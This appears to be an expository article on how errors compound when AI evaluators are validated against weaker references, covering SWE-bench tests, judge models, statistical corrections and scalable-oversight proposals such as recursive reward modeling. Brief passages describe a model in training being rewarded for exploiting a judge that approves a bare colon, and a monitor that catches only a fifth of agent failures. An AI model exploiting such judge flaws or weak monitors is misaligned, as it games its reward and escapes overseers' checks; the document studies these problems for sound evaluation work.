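# How errors compound when each layer of evaluation is validated by a weaker proxy

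## What a validation chain is

A validation chain is a series of evaluators in which people trust each one because it agrees with the next. Such chains are common in artificial intelligence, where developers rarely have time to check every output. They rely on a test suite, an answer key or another AI model, usually because its results matched those of some other check. That comparison has its own weaknesses, and an error in it can affect how developers rank systems, which outputs they keep and what the next model learns.

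### A chain from software testing

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task gives a language model the text of an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code as it was before a developer resolved the issue. The model writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program applies the patch and runs the relevant tests, and the task counts as resolved if they all pass. The tests and a reference solution come from the pull request, or proposed change, that originally resolved the issue. The benchmark includes only pull requests that the project's maintainers merged into the code. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors for other programming languages, issues that include images, and longer tasks.

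When a model submits a patch, the program checks that the patch applies and the tests pass. This assumes that the tests check everything the issue requires and nothing more. Tests with gaps can pass a patch that leaves the bug in place. Tests that are too specific can reject a reasonable, correct fix, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for SWE-bench tasks where this would happen.

The evidence that the tests are valid comes from the reference solution. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after applying it, and discarded any task without at least one test that went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call functions introduced by the reference solution, since another programmer would be unlikely to guess the names. These filters are useful, but they involve running the tests on only one correct program, the reference solution, and one incorrect program,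 the unrepaired code. It remains an assumption that the tests would accept a different correct fix and reject a half-correct one. Some newer benchmarks examine this assumption. *ProgramGym* (2026) screens out tests that pass without depending on the function they are meant to examine, and *GameEngineBench* (2026) runs its tests on both the reference solutions and deliberately broken copies of them.

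The only check on the reference solution from outside the pull request is the merge. A maintainer accepted the change, and everyone further along the chain assumes it works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that AI coding agents wrote to make programs more efficient. Nine of the 30 merged fixes gave no significant gain on their main workload or made it worse. Slow code is harder to spot in review than a crash, so the figure does not carry over to the human bug fixes in SWE-bench. But it does show that a maintainer can approve and merge a change whose effect has not been tested.

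One could also ask why the maintainers deserve trust. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that every judge needs a judge. The regress stops only where a chain reaches something of a different kind: the kernel of a proof checker (the small program that verifies each step of a formal proof), a definition, or a conventional standard such as the fixed units to which laboratories calibrate their instruments. The SWE-bench chain reaches none of these and stops at a person's approval.

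### Terms

The *target* is what we want to know or reward, here whether the patch resolves the issue. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the target, such as passing the tests. The *verifier* is whatever gives the verdict on an output, which may be a test suite, an answer checker, a proof checker or a model acting as judge. A *reference* is what we check the verifier against, such as an answer key, a reference solution, human labels or an earlier model's verdicts.

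A verifier makes a *false accept* when it passes a wrong output and a *false reject* when it fails a right one. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false reject. A model asked for the tension in a rope answered P/(3√6). The answer key gave the same quantity as √6P/18, but an automatic checker that compares the form of expressions gave the model no credit.

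Verifying is harder than solving in one respect, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerifierBench*. A solver needs only one valid solution, while a verifier must accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. They had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks, then tested the verifiers on solutions known to be valid or invalid. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. Most of the false rejects that Yin and colleagues analyzed came from verifiers that rejected every solution. Such a verifier is useless even though it never makes a false accept, so it helps to combine the two error rates in Youden's index, *J*, which is 1 minus the false accept rate minus the false reject rate. *J* is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that rejects everything or accepts everything.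 The best model in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, reached about 0.62.

Models in that experiment could test their verifiers before handing them in, but their tests often missed the fault. One verifier required the raw text of a command to be in a particular data format, which the task did not demand. The model tested it only on commands that were already parsed, so the test never checked this requirement, and the verifier later failed all seven valid solutions. A mistake that two layers make on the same items is a *shared error*, and comparing the layers does not reveal it. The SWE-bench chain is clearly open to shared errors, because a developer who misread an issue could have made the same mistake in both the solution and the tests.

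*Ground truth* is a determination of the target that does not rely on the validation chain being tested. The term refers to how the answer was reached, not to how certain it is. For example, Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers to CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, so their experts derived answers independently. The experts may have made mistakes, but they could not have copied any from the official answers.

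### Judge models and reward training

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's output using criteria or a scoring guide. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that judges are cheaper and faster than people, and that strong ones have agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It also notes that the order in which two answers appear can sway judges, and that they tend to favor their own writing. A judge may return the same grade every time and still agree poorly with people.

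Verifiers of all kinds can also supply rewards for training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the developer DeepSeek, describes a typical procedure. For each question, the model being trained writes 16 answers. A program scores each one by comparing the final result with an answer key in mathematics or running test cases in programming. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, with the result divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the four have an advantage of about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits that keep each adjustment small. If one of the four was a false accept, training reinforces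 it as strongly as the three correct answers.

Qualities such as helpfulness have no answer key, so DeepSeek trained a reward model, a network that predicts a score, on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, supplied the preferences by judging each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The new model therefore learned helpfulness from a reward model trained on an older model's judgments.

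### Verdicts, scores and training signals

A validation chain can produce a verdict on one output, an estimate of an average score, or a training signal. The same error may be harmless in one use and serious in another.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 750 of 1,000 answers are right, the judge rejects 75 right answers and accepts 75 wrong ones, so it reports the correct score of 75%. Yet 150 of its verdicts are wrong, which matters to anyone who has to act on a particular answer. The errors also cancel out only when 75% of the answers are right. If 50% were right, the same judge would report 60%, and if 90% were right, it would report 84%.

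A judge's errors do less harm when comparing two systems, provided that it errs at the same rates on both. The judge just described, whose J is 0.6, would shrink a true gap of ten points to six but leave the order unchanged. If the judge is more lenient toward one system's style, the gap may widen, vanish or reverse, and grading more tasks does not help. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes this last point about trials of new product versions.

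Good overall agreement can also hide poor verdicts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used a judge to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable. But its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random picking that perfect choices would have achieved. Much of the agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. It therefore makes sense to decide whether one is judging a single response or a whole system before choosing the judge, as *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends.

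Training differs from both of these uses because the model's outputs change in response to the errors. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), errors that occur at random, depending only on whether an answer is right, mainly weaken the signal roughly in proportion to J. A judge with a J of 0.6 would then mostly slow learning down. But some errors are triggered by particular features of a response. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approve a response containing only a colon. This hardly matters in an ordinary evaluation, since almost no system answers with a colon. A model in training that happens to try it, however, will be rewarded, and training will make colons more likely. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes the same distinction. Errors average out when the verifier ranks behavior produced without regard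 to its scores, but one rare region of wrong scores can spoil the verifier as a source of reward.

### Why references are often weaker than what they check

In AI evaluation, the reference is often weaker than what it is used to check, whereas a laboratory's standard weight is more exact than the scales it tests. One reason is the amount of expert time a stronger reference requires. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the revision of a single coding benchmark, 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on tasks flagged as possibly faulty. Ansari and colleagues audited only 56 of 70 CritPt problems because they lacked people with the right expertise. Developers therefore extend the human judgments they have to cover more items. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 items in a code-quality test and a model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39, so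 agreement with that reference is mostly agreement with a model.

Researchers also keep using older models as graders because they are cheap and their record is known. *Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026) used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written medical summaries. It justified relying on GPT-4.1 by citing the model's score of 0.707 for agreement with physicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Physicians also disagree with each other in about 22.5% of cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), which argues that this caps the agreement any grader could reach.

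Finally, systems overtake the people who wrote the answers. In September 2024, doctors could still improve models' answers by editing them on HealthBench, the medical benchmark those physicians' grades come from. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model outscored the doctors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, though GPT-4.1 was also the grader, so the result calls for some caution. Once a system is better than its answer key, most of its recorded mistakes are errors in the key. Ansari and colleagues had experts review 152 recorded mistakes from three sets of physics exercises and traced 148 of them to the benchmark or its grader. They looked only at questions where every attempt by a leading model had been marked wrong. This selection favors faulty questions, so the share is not an error rate for the benchmarks as a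 whole, but a low score on those questions was very weak evidence of poor physics.

### The question in dispute

Views differ on how errors behave as chains grow longer and as one generation of AI systems supplies the references for the next. One view is that errors accumulate, because each layer inherits mistakes from its reference and adds its own. The same worry applies to recursive reward modeling, a proposal to have AI systems help people evaluate more capable ones. A second view is that redundancy reduces errors, since checks that fail for different reasons can catch one another's mistakes. A third, more optimistic view is that a measure can become better than the standard that first justified it, and may even end up correcting that standard. A fourth is that only fresh ground truth helps, because comparisons within a chain cannot expose an error that all its layers share.

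## What agreement with an imperfect reference can show

All four views make claims about how errors pass between layers, and the smallest chain has one verifier and one reference. Suppose a judge model agrees with an answer key on 90% of items, and the key is wrong on 10%. The judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and further comparison with the same key will not narrow that range. Medical statisticians worked out much of the mathematics decades ago, because they often had to compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that also made mistakes.

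### One verifier and one reference

Let the reference be wrong on a share *a* of the items, and let the verifier disagree with it on a share *b*. Each verdict is either pass or fail. If the reference is right, the verifier is wrong wherever it disagrees. If the reference is wrong, the verifier is wrong wherever it agrees, and right wherever it disagrees, since there is only one other verdict to give. The verifier's true error is therefore

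*a* + *b* − 2*c*,

where *c* is the share of items on which the reference is wrong and the verifier disagrees with it. This overlap can be as small as zero, which gives an error of *a* + *b* (provided that the sum is no more than 100%). It can't be larger than the smaller of *a* and *b*, which gives an error of |*a* − *b*|. If the verifier's disagreements are independent of the reference's mistakes, *c* is *ab* and the error is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. With both shares at 10%, the range is 0 to 20%, and independence gives 18%.

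The estimate depends heavily on which errors are assumed to be independent. The 18% figure suits a verifier that copies the reference and makes random slips. For a judge that assesses each output directly, it may be more natural to assume that its errors are independent of the reference's. If its true error rate is *e*, it will disagree with the reference on a share *b* = *a* + *e* − 2*ae* of items, so *e* = (*b* − *a*)/(1 − 2*a*). When *a* and *b* are both 10%, *e* is zero. The same two measurements therefore imply an error rate of 18% or zero, depending on an assumption that they cannot test.

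*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) makes the more optimistic assumption that the errors are independent and the labeler's error rate is known. It asks how many imperfectly labeled items are worth one perfectly labeled item, and finds that the number can be surprisingly low. If 10% of the labels are wrong, comparing the variances of the two estimates gives about two for a classifier with 20% error and about eight for one with 2% error, so more imperfect labels are needed to replace each perfect one as the classifier improves. The paper also derives upper and lower bounds for the case where the errors are not independent.

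When the reference is less accurate than the system being evaluated, nearly all of the measured error can come from the reference. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) reported in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from email users or outside adjudicators contain more errors than the best spam filters make. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to have an error rate between 5.5% and 6.5%.

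The 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in which 220 patients take a new test and an older one. The older test is wrong about 15 patients, and the two tests disagree about nine, so the new test could be wrong about anywhere from six to 24. It is actually wrong about eight, because the older test is wrong in eight of the nine disagreements. Seven of the new test's eight mistakes concern patients whom the older test also got wrong, so a comparison of the two sets of results would show only one of the mistakes as a disagreement.

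The FDA advises against calculating accuracy by having an expert settle the disagreements and then correcting the reference. In its example, this would raise agreement from 95.9% to 99.5% but leave the seven shared errors, because nobody re-examined the patients on whom the tests agreed. Even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise agreement. An unbiased estimate requires checking at least some of the agreed cases as well, using the best available method.

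The same problem affects *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which tested a classifier called Laya. The test labels came from the same generator as Laya's training labels, so both carried the same kind of error. An independent labeler disagreed with the test labels on 37 items. Laya's accuracy was 86.9% against the original labels, and would be 88.0% if matching either labeler counted as correct. The paper concludes that label disagreement explains 11% of Laya's mistakes. This is useful, but accepting a match with either labeler can only raise the score. Laya matched the original labels on about 60% of the disputed items, and some of those matches may be shared errors that were scored as correct. The other 89% of the recorded mistakes are known to be mistakes only if the two labelers are right whenever they agree.

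### Why agreement can rank verifiers in the wrong order

Suppose two verifiers are tested against a reference that is 90% accurate. The first is 98% accurate, and its errors are independent of the reference's. It agrees with the reference when both are right, on 88.2% of items, and when both are wrong, on another 0.2%, for a total of 88.4%. The second copies all the reference's verdicts, including its mistakes, so it agrees with the reference 100% of the time but is only 90% accurate. A developer choosing by agreement would pick the second verifier, which makes five times as many errors as the first.

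Because this reference is wrong on 10% of items, a perfect verifier would agree with it on exactly 90%. Any higher agreement is evidence of shared errors. A verifier that disagrees with the reference on only 4% of items, for example, must repeat its mistakes on at least 6% of items. But drawing this conclusion requires knowing the reference's error rate from another source. When agreement is low and that rate is unknown, the verifier may be better or worse than the reference, and the FDA warns that there is no statistical way to determine which.

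Even a modest tendency for two tests to make the same mistakes can make a new test look much more accurate than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a fifth of patients have the disease, and the reference test detects half of them and has no false positives. A new test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 80% if the two tests' errors are independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick patients, it appears to detect 96%, because the patients the reference detects are then easier for the new test to detect than sick patients in general.

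Shared errors can also come from how people produce the reference. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), human labelers checked a judge model's decisions about whether recommended items were in a catalog. The labeling form showed them the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls their labels toward the verdict.

Agreement is also misleading when most outputs are right. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the feedback-writing models and found about 92.5% of it valid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, although its *J*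 is only 0.21. A program that accepted everything would agree 92.5% of the time with a *J* of zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback and rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, for a *J* of 0.37, but with the same share of valid feedback it would agree only about 82% of the time. Ranking these three by agreement therefore gives the reverse of ranking them by *J*, which measures how well they distinguish valid feedback from invalid.

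Reporting the two error rates separately solves this problem, but only if the reference is right. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs are right and the reference misjudges 10% of the right outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. It rejects 90 right outputs and 90 wrong ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. A perfect verifier would accept those 90 right outputs, so its false accept rate measured against the reference would be 50%, and its *J* would be 0.49 instead of 1. If there were equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, its *J* would be 0.8. Results from one benchmark may therefore not hold on another where systems succeed more or less often, even if neither the verifier nor the reference has changed.

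### Longer chains

*J* is the difference between the rates at which an evaluator accepts right and wrong outputs. It is useful in longer chains because it multiplies across layers if each layer's verdict depends only on the verdict of the layer before it. Suppose the reference accepts right outputs at rate *s* and wrong ones at rate *f*, so that its *J* is *J*₁ = *s* − *f*. Suppose also that the verifier accepts a share *g* of the outputs the reference rejects and a share *g* + *J*₂ of those the reference accepts, so that its *J* measured against the reference is *J*₂. The verifier then accepts right outputs at rate *g* + *J*₂*s* and wrong ones at rate *g* + *J*₂*f*, a difference of *J*₂(*s* − *f*), or *J*₁*J*₂. A third layer multiplies this by *J*₃, and so on. In matrix terms, as Gupta and Joshi note, *J* is the determinant of an evaluator's table of error rates, and determinants multiply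 when one matrix is applied after another.

If each layer reverses 10% of the passes and 10% of the fails it receives, its *J* is 0.8. After *k* links, the chain's *J* is 0.8^*k* and its total error is (1 − 0.8^*k*)/2. The error is 18% after two links, 24% after three and 45% after ten, which is little better than flipping a coin. Each link adds less error than the one before because a layer sometimes reverses a verdict that was already wrong.

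One-sided errors behave differently. If each layer accepts everything the previous layer accepted, plus 20% of what it rejected, each *J* is again 0.8 and the total after ten links is again 0.11. But this chain accepts every right output and 89% of wrong ones. If 90% of the outputs are right, only about 9% of the final verdicts are wrong, and anyone who looks only at the overall error rate will think the chain is working well. The failure is obvious only on the wrong outputs, which are usually the ones the chain is supposed to catch.

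The condition behind the product rule is strong. It fits a chain of copies, but a judge model learns from earlier verdicts and also reads the response itself, so it may be right where its reference was wrong. Without the condition, ten layers that each reverse 10% of the previous layer's verdicts could leave every final verdict wrong, if each reversed a different tenth of the items, or every final verdict right, if the later layers undid the earlier mistakes.

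Two judges' errors can be independent among right outputs and among wrong ones without being independent overall. Suppose half of all outputs are wrong, and each judge accepts 20% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. Each judge then has an overall error rate of 10%. If their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 1% of items. If their errors are independent among the wrong outputs, both are wrong on 20% of 20% of half the items, or 2%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) attributes an incorrect formula in earlier work to confusing these two kinds of independence. A high rate of joint failure therefore doesn't show that two judges have the same blind spot, since both may err more often on wrong outputs.

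### Correlations between graded scores

Many judges give graded scores, and developers often report how strongly those scores correlate with a reference. Let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between the target and the reference, and *r*₂₃ the correlation between the reference and the judge. The correlation between the target and the judge, *r*₁₃, must satisfy

*r*₁₃ ≥ *r*₁₂*r*₂₃ − √((1 − *r*₁₂²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)).

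*When is correlation transitive?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves this by splitting both the target and the judge's score into a part that follows the reference and a remainder that does not. The parts that follow the reference contribute the product *r*₁₂*r*₂₃ to the correlation between the target and the score. The remainders may raise or lower that correlation, and it reaches the bound when they are perfectly negatively correlated. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation equals the product.

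A correlation can also be treated as the cosine of an angle, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees. In the worst case the angles add up, so two links make 52 degrees and guarantee a correlation of only 0.62. Three links guarantee only 0.22, and four exceed 90 degrees, so a positive correlation is no longer guaranteed. The table compares these limits with the product rule, and does the same for chains of pass-or-fail verdicts with 10% disagreement at each link.

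| Links | Correlation if links multiply (0.9 each) | Lowest possible correlation | Error if links multiply (10% each) | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 24% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.35 | −1 | 45% | 100% |

The post shows that the product is also the right average if the variables are like directions chosen at random in space. The layers of an evaluation probably aren't like this, so knowing what drives the scores is more useful here than any general rule. Suppose a reference only partly measures factual accuracy, and a judge trained on it also gives higher scores for a confident tone. If confident answers tend to be less accurate, the remainders are negatively correlated, and the judge's correlation with accuracy will be lower than the product. If the judge instead measures some part of accuracy that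 the reference misses, the correlation will be higher than the product.

Reversals do occur in real data. A Good Morning America column describes an example that the statisticians Langford, Schwertman and Owens took from New York Yankees batting records. Players with more triples (hits that take the batter to third base) tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs. But players with more triples tended to have fewer home runs.

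A judge's correlation with a reference and the reference's correlation with the target guarantee a positive correlation between judge and target only if their squares add up to more than 1. Landesberg's judge, whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference, would need a reference that correlated above 0.88 with the target. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, calculated which pairs of correlations guarantee a given third one, to connect variables from different studies. The bound holds only if all the correlations describe the same population. If researchers compared a reference with experts on medical questions, and then compared a judge with that reference on general chat, the two figures would guarantee nothing about the judge on medical questions.

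Pass-or-fail verdicts are somewhat safer than the worst case for graded scores suggests. If every layer passes half the items, a correlation of 0.9 between adjacent layers means they disagree on 5% of items. After two such links, the first and last layers disagree on at most 10%, so their correlation is at least 0.8. After four links, it is at least 0.6.

### Correcting a score for known errors

If one knows a verifier's error rates, one can recover the true share of right outputs without knowing which verdicts are wrong. The verifier passes a share of the wrong outputs equal to its false accept rate and a larger share of the right ones, the difference being *J*. The observed pass rate is therefore the false accept rate plus *J* times the true rate, which rearranges to

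true rate = (observed rate − false accept rate) / *J*.

This correction comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for judge models. The formula fails when *J* is zero, because the verifier then passes the same share of outputs however many are right. The judge in Lee and colleagues' example has a false accept rate of 30% and a *J* of 0.6, so a reported score of 60% becomes (60 − 30)/0.6, or 50%.

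How much the correction changes a score depends on the uncorrected score. False accepts and false rejects cancel when the true rate equals the false accept rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge recognized 87.1% of matching pairs and correctly rejected 96.8% of the others, so its errors cancel at a match rate of about 20%. Pairs of AI reviewers matched at roughly that rate, so the correction changed their result by less than a percentage point. Pairs that included a human matched only 5% to 8% of the time. The correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%, because most of those apparent matches would be false.

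In practice, people have to estimate the error rates, and mistakes in those estimates carry over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues recommend measuring the rates on a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also graded. Suppose the judge with the reported score of 60% accepts 30% of wrong answers, but the estimate is 25%. The corrected score becomes 53.8% instead of 50%. An estimate of 35% gives 45.5%. Mistakes of this size are to be expected, since with 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, the estimated false accept rate would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

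Overestimating the false accept rate by one point lowers the corrected score by about (1 − true rate)/*J* points, and overestimating the false reject rate by one point raises it by about (true rate)/*J* points. Small mistakes in estimating these rates therefore matter more when the judge is weak. The judge with a *J* of 0.21 accepts 75% of wrong outputs and rejects 4% of right ones, so if 92.5% of outputs are right, it reports 94.4%. If the false reject rate is estimated at 2%, the corrected score is 84.5%. If it is estimated at 6%, the corrected score is 102%, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns about small values of *J*.

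*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three human-labeled examples of out-of-catalog items for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates there fell below zero, which is impossible. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two experimental conditions, which shrank from 11.3 points to 3.2. With uncertainty in the error rates included, the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so even the direction of the difference was unclear. The raw comparison looked much more certain only because it ignored the scorer's errors.

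A judge that misses most failures can make a system look safe. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that carry out transactions detected about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper uses the correction to suggest that the true failure rate could be three to six times the reported rate. It treats this as a rough illustration because nobody had measured the false alarm rate and detecting a pattern is not the same as detecting each failure. When the judge reports no failures, its verdicts cannot put an upper limit on the true rate, so people have to check some of the conversations themselves.

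The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the calibration set. It sometimes works well. Jain and colleagues used human labels for five models to estimate the judges' error rates and the quality of the feedback together, and got within 1.2 points of the true score, while the worst single judge was off by 17.6. But in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers and only 17% of a stronger model's. Suppose it rejected 10% of right answers from both. If the stronger model were right 80% of the time, a correction based on the weaker model's rates would put its score at about 98%.

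An alternative called prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by *J*. It starts with the average human grade on a calibration set from the system under test, then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average on the full test set and its average on the calibration set. The multiple is chosen to reduce the variance, so a poor judge contributes little to the estimate. However, each new system needs its own human grades, whereas Rogan and Gladen's correction can be reused as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

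Both methods take the human grades as correct, so errors in those grades can badly distort the corrected score. If the perfect verifier with an apparent false accept rate of 50% gave a new system its true score of 70%, a correction based on the apparent rates would change that to 41%. Gart and Buck dealt with imperfect references in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues and Brenner later developed further corrections. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* builds on their work and gives full derivations. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared Staquet's and Brenner's methods in simulations. Both of these methods require the reference's error rates, which cannot be estimated from the comparison between the test and the reference.

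Most such methods also assume that the errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) describes experiments by Holodnak and colleagues in which estimates based on this assumption became less reliable as labelers' errors became more dependent. Without this assumption, one can report a range instead of a single estimate. *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference* (2018) derives such ranges for a test's true error rates when the reference's error rates are known. Some of the ranges are narrow enough to be useful, and others are very wide.

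## The view that errors grow with each layer

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI published two closely related proposals for training AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. Both use each generation of AI to help evaluate or teach the next, so a long validation chain is part of the design. Every system in the chain is meant to be *aligned*, meaning that it acts as its users intend. If errors accumulate along the chain, the damage may go unnoticed, because people cannot judge the last systems' outputs directly. The researchers raised this problem themselves.

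### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds on ordinary reward modeling, in which a reward model trained on a person's feedback supplies the rewards for an AI agent. This works only if the person can tell good results from bad ones. In recursive reward modeling, the person first trains an agent *A*₁ on a task simple enough to judge without help. *A*₁ then helps the person evaluate *A*₂, which has a harder task, and in general *A*ₖ₋₁ helps evaluate *A*ₖ. The helper might summarize large amounts of data, supply background information, explain what is happening inside the new agent, or solve part of the problem.

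One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Feedback would be slow and expensive, because someone would have to read each novel to the end. An assistant agent could summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs even if they couldn't write a novel, so a person can train the assistant with reward modeling too. The person then grades the novels with the assistant's help.

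The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They acknowledge that judging a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as producing it, unless the agent also has to explain its answer.

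As *k* rises, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on the agents. The person still gives feedback at every level, but the checks must cover everything that matters. If they omit some aspect of a novel, such as whether the ending makes sense, training may push that aspect in any direction.

Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether errors accumulate. One agent's mistakes could lead to larger mistakes in training the next, or the process might reduce them, for example by using groups of agents or training agents to look for mistakes. Leike and colleagues think that if the accumulation could be limited, and reward modeling itself produced aligned agents, one could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned. One would show that the first agent is aligned and that each aligned agent leads to another aligned agent.

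Induction requires the property to survive every step, and a property that weakens slightly each time may not last. Suppose that training adds a 1% error rate at each stage, and that each agent also inherits λ times the error rate of the agent before it. If λ is 0.5, the error rate levels off at 2%. If λ is 1, it reaches 8% after eight agents, and if λ is 1.5, it reaches 49%. A λ below 1 may still not keep the error rate low. In the earlier chain of copies with 10% disagreement at each link, λ is 0.8, but the error rate still approaches 50% because each layer adds new errors. An inductive argument would need evidence that both λ and the new errors at each stage are small.

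### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification. Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modeling as a version of this method. To answer a hard question, a human expert breaks it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of an AI model and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answers, and the improved model assists the expert in the next round.

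At first the model answers at random, so the expert effectively works alone, and the model learns to answer only what the expert can answer unaided. The expert can then break slightly harder questions into those simple ones. For example, the question of which of two public transit designs to choose splits into questions about usefulness, cost and risks, and the cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains that with unlimited training the process would approach a huge tree of people consulting one another.

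Errors can enter each round when the expert combines wrong answers or when the model imitates the result imperfectly. Christiano and colleagues observed both in a task where the model is given a rule for rearranging 64 items and must find where one item ends up after many applications. To find the result of 32 applications, the combined system of expert and model first finds the result of 16, then the result of another 16 from there. The combined system was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was one level down, because it needed several right answers to produce one. The model was always less accurate than the combined system it was imitating.

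These losses can add up quickly. Working out 32 applications in this way takes 16 answers about pairs of applications. If each answer had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, and nothing else went wrong, the final answer would be right only 85% of the time.

The method learned this task and four others almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, but the conditions were favorable. A hand-written program replaced the human expert, and it received correct answers to certain basic questions without going through the model. In a task about finding the shortest path through a network, it used such questions to check whether the steps the model proposed existed. The system could therefore compare some of the model's answers with the facts at every level. The paper acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether people can break up real problems like this.

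In 2016, Christiano warned that naive repetition would make such a system steadily less reliable. Suppose an answer depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one bad decision ruins the answer. The answer will fail about 10% of the time. If a model learns to imitate this process, failures included, and the next answer combines ten of the model's answers, the failure rate rises to 63%. After a third round, failure is almost certain. Starting with a lower failure rate only delays this, since even a rate of one in a million reaches 63% after six rounds. To address this, Christiano proposed having several agents vote on each decision.

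The calculation assumes that one bad decision ruins everything. Christiano was mainly concerned with agents that act against their users' interests, and one such agent might well be enough to do that. But an expert comparing transit systems could notice and ignore an absurd cost estimate. How fast errors grow therefore depends on how the answers are combined as well as how many there are.

### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

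In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky raised objections that would apply even if every agent in the system meant well. The same document includes Christiano's replies.

One objection is that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Yudkowsky imagines good people who each carry out a small part of a huge computation without seeing the whole. If the computation produces something that none of them understands, their good intentions can't influence what it does. The same could happen in amplification if agents that each work for a single day, long enough to learn algebra, somehow invented an advanced method for training neural networks.

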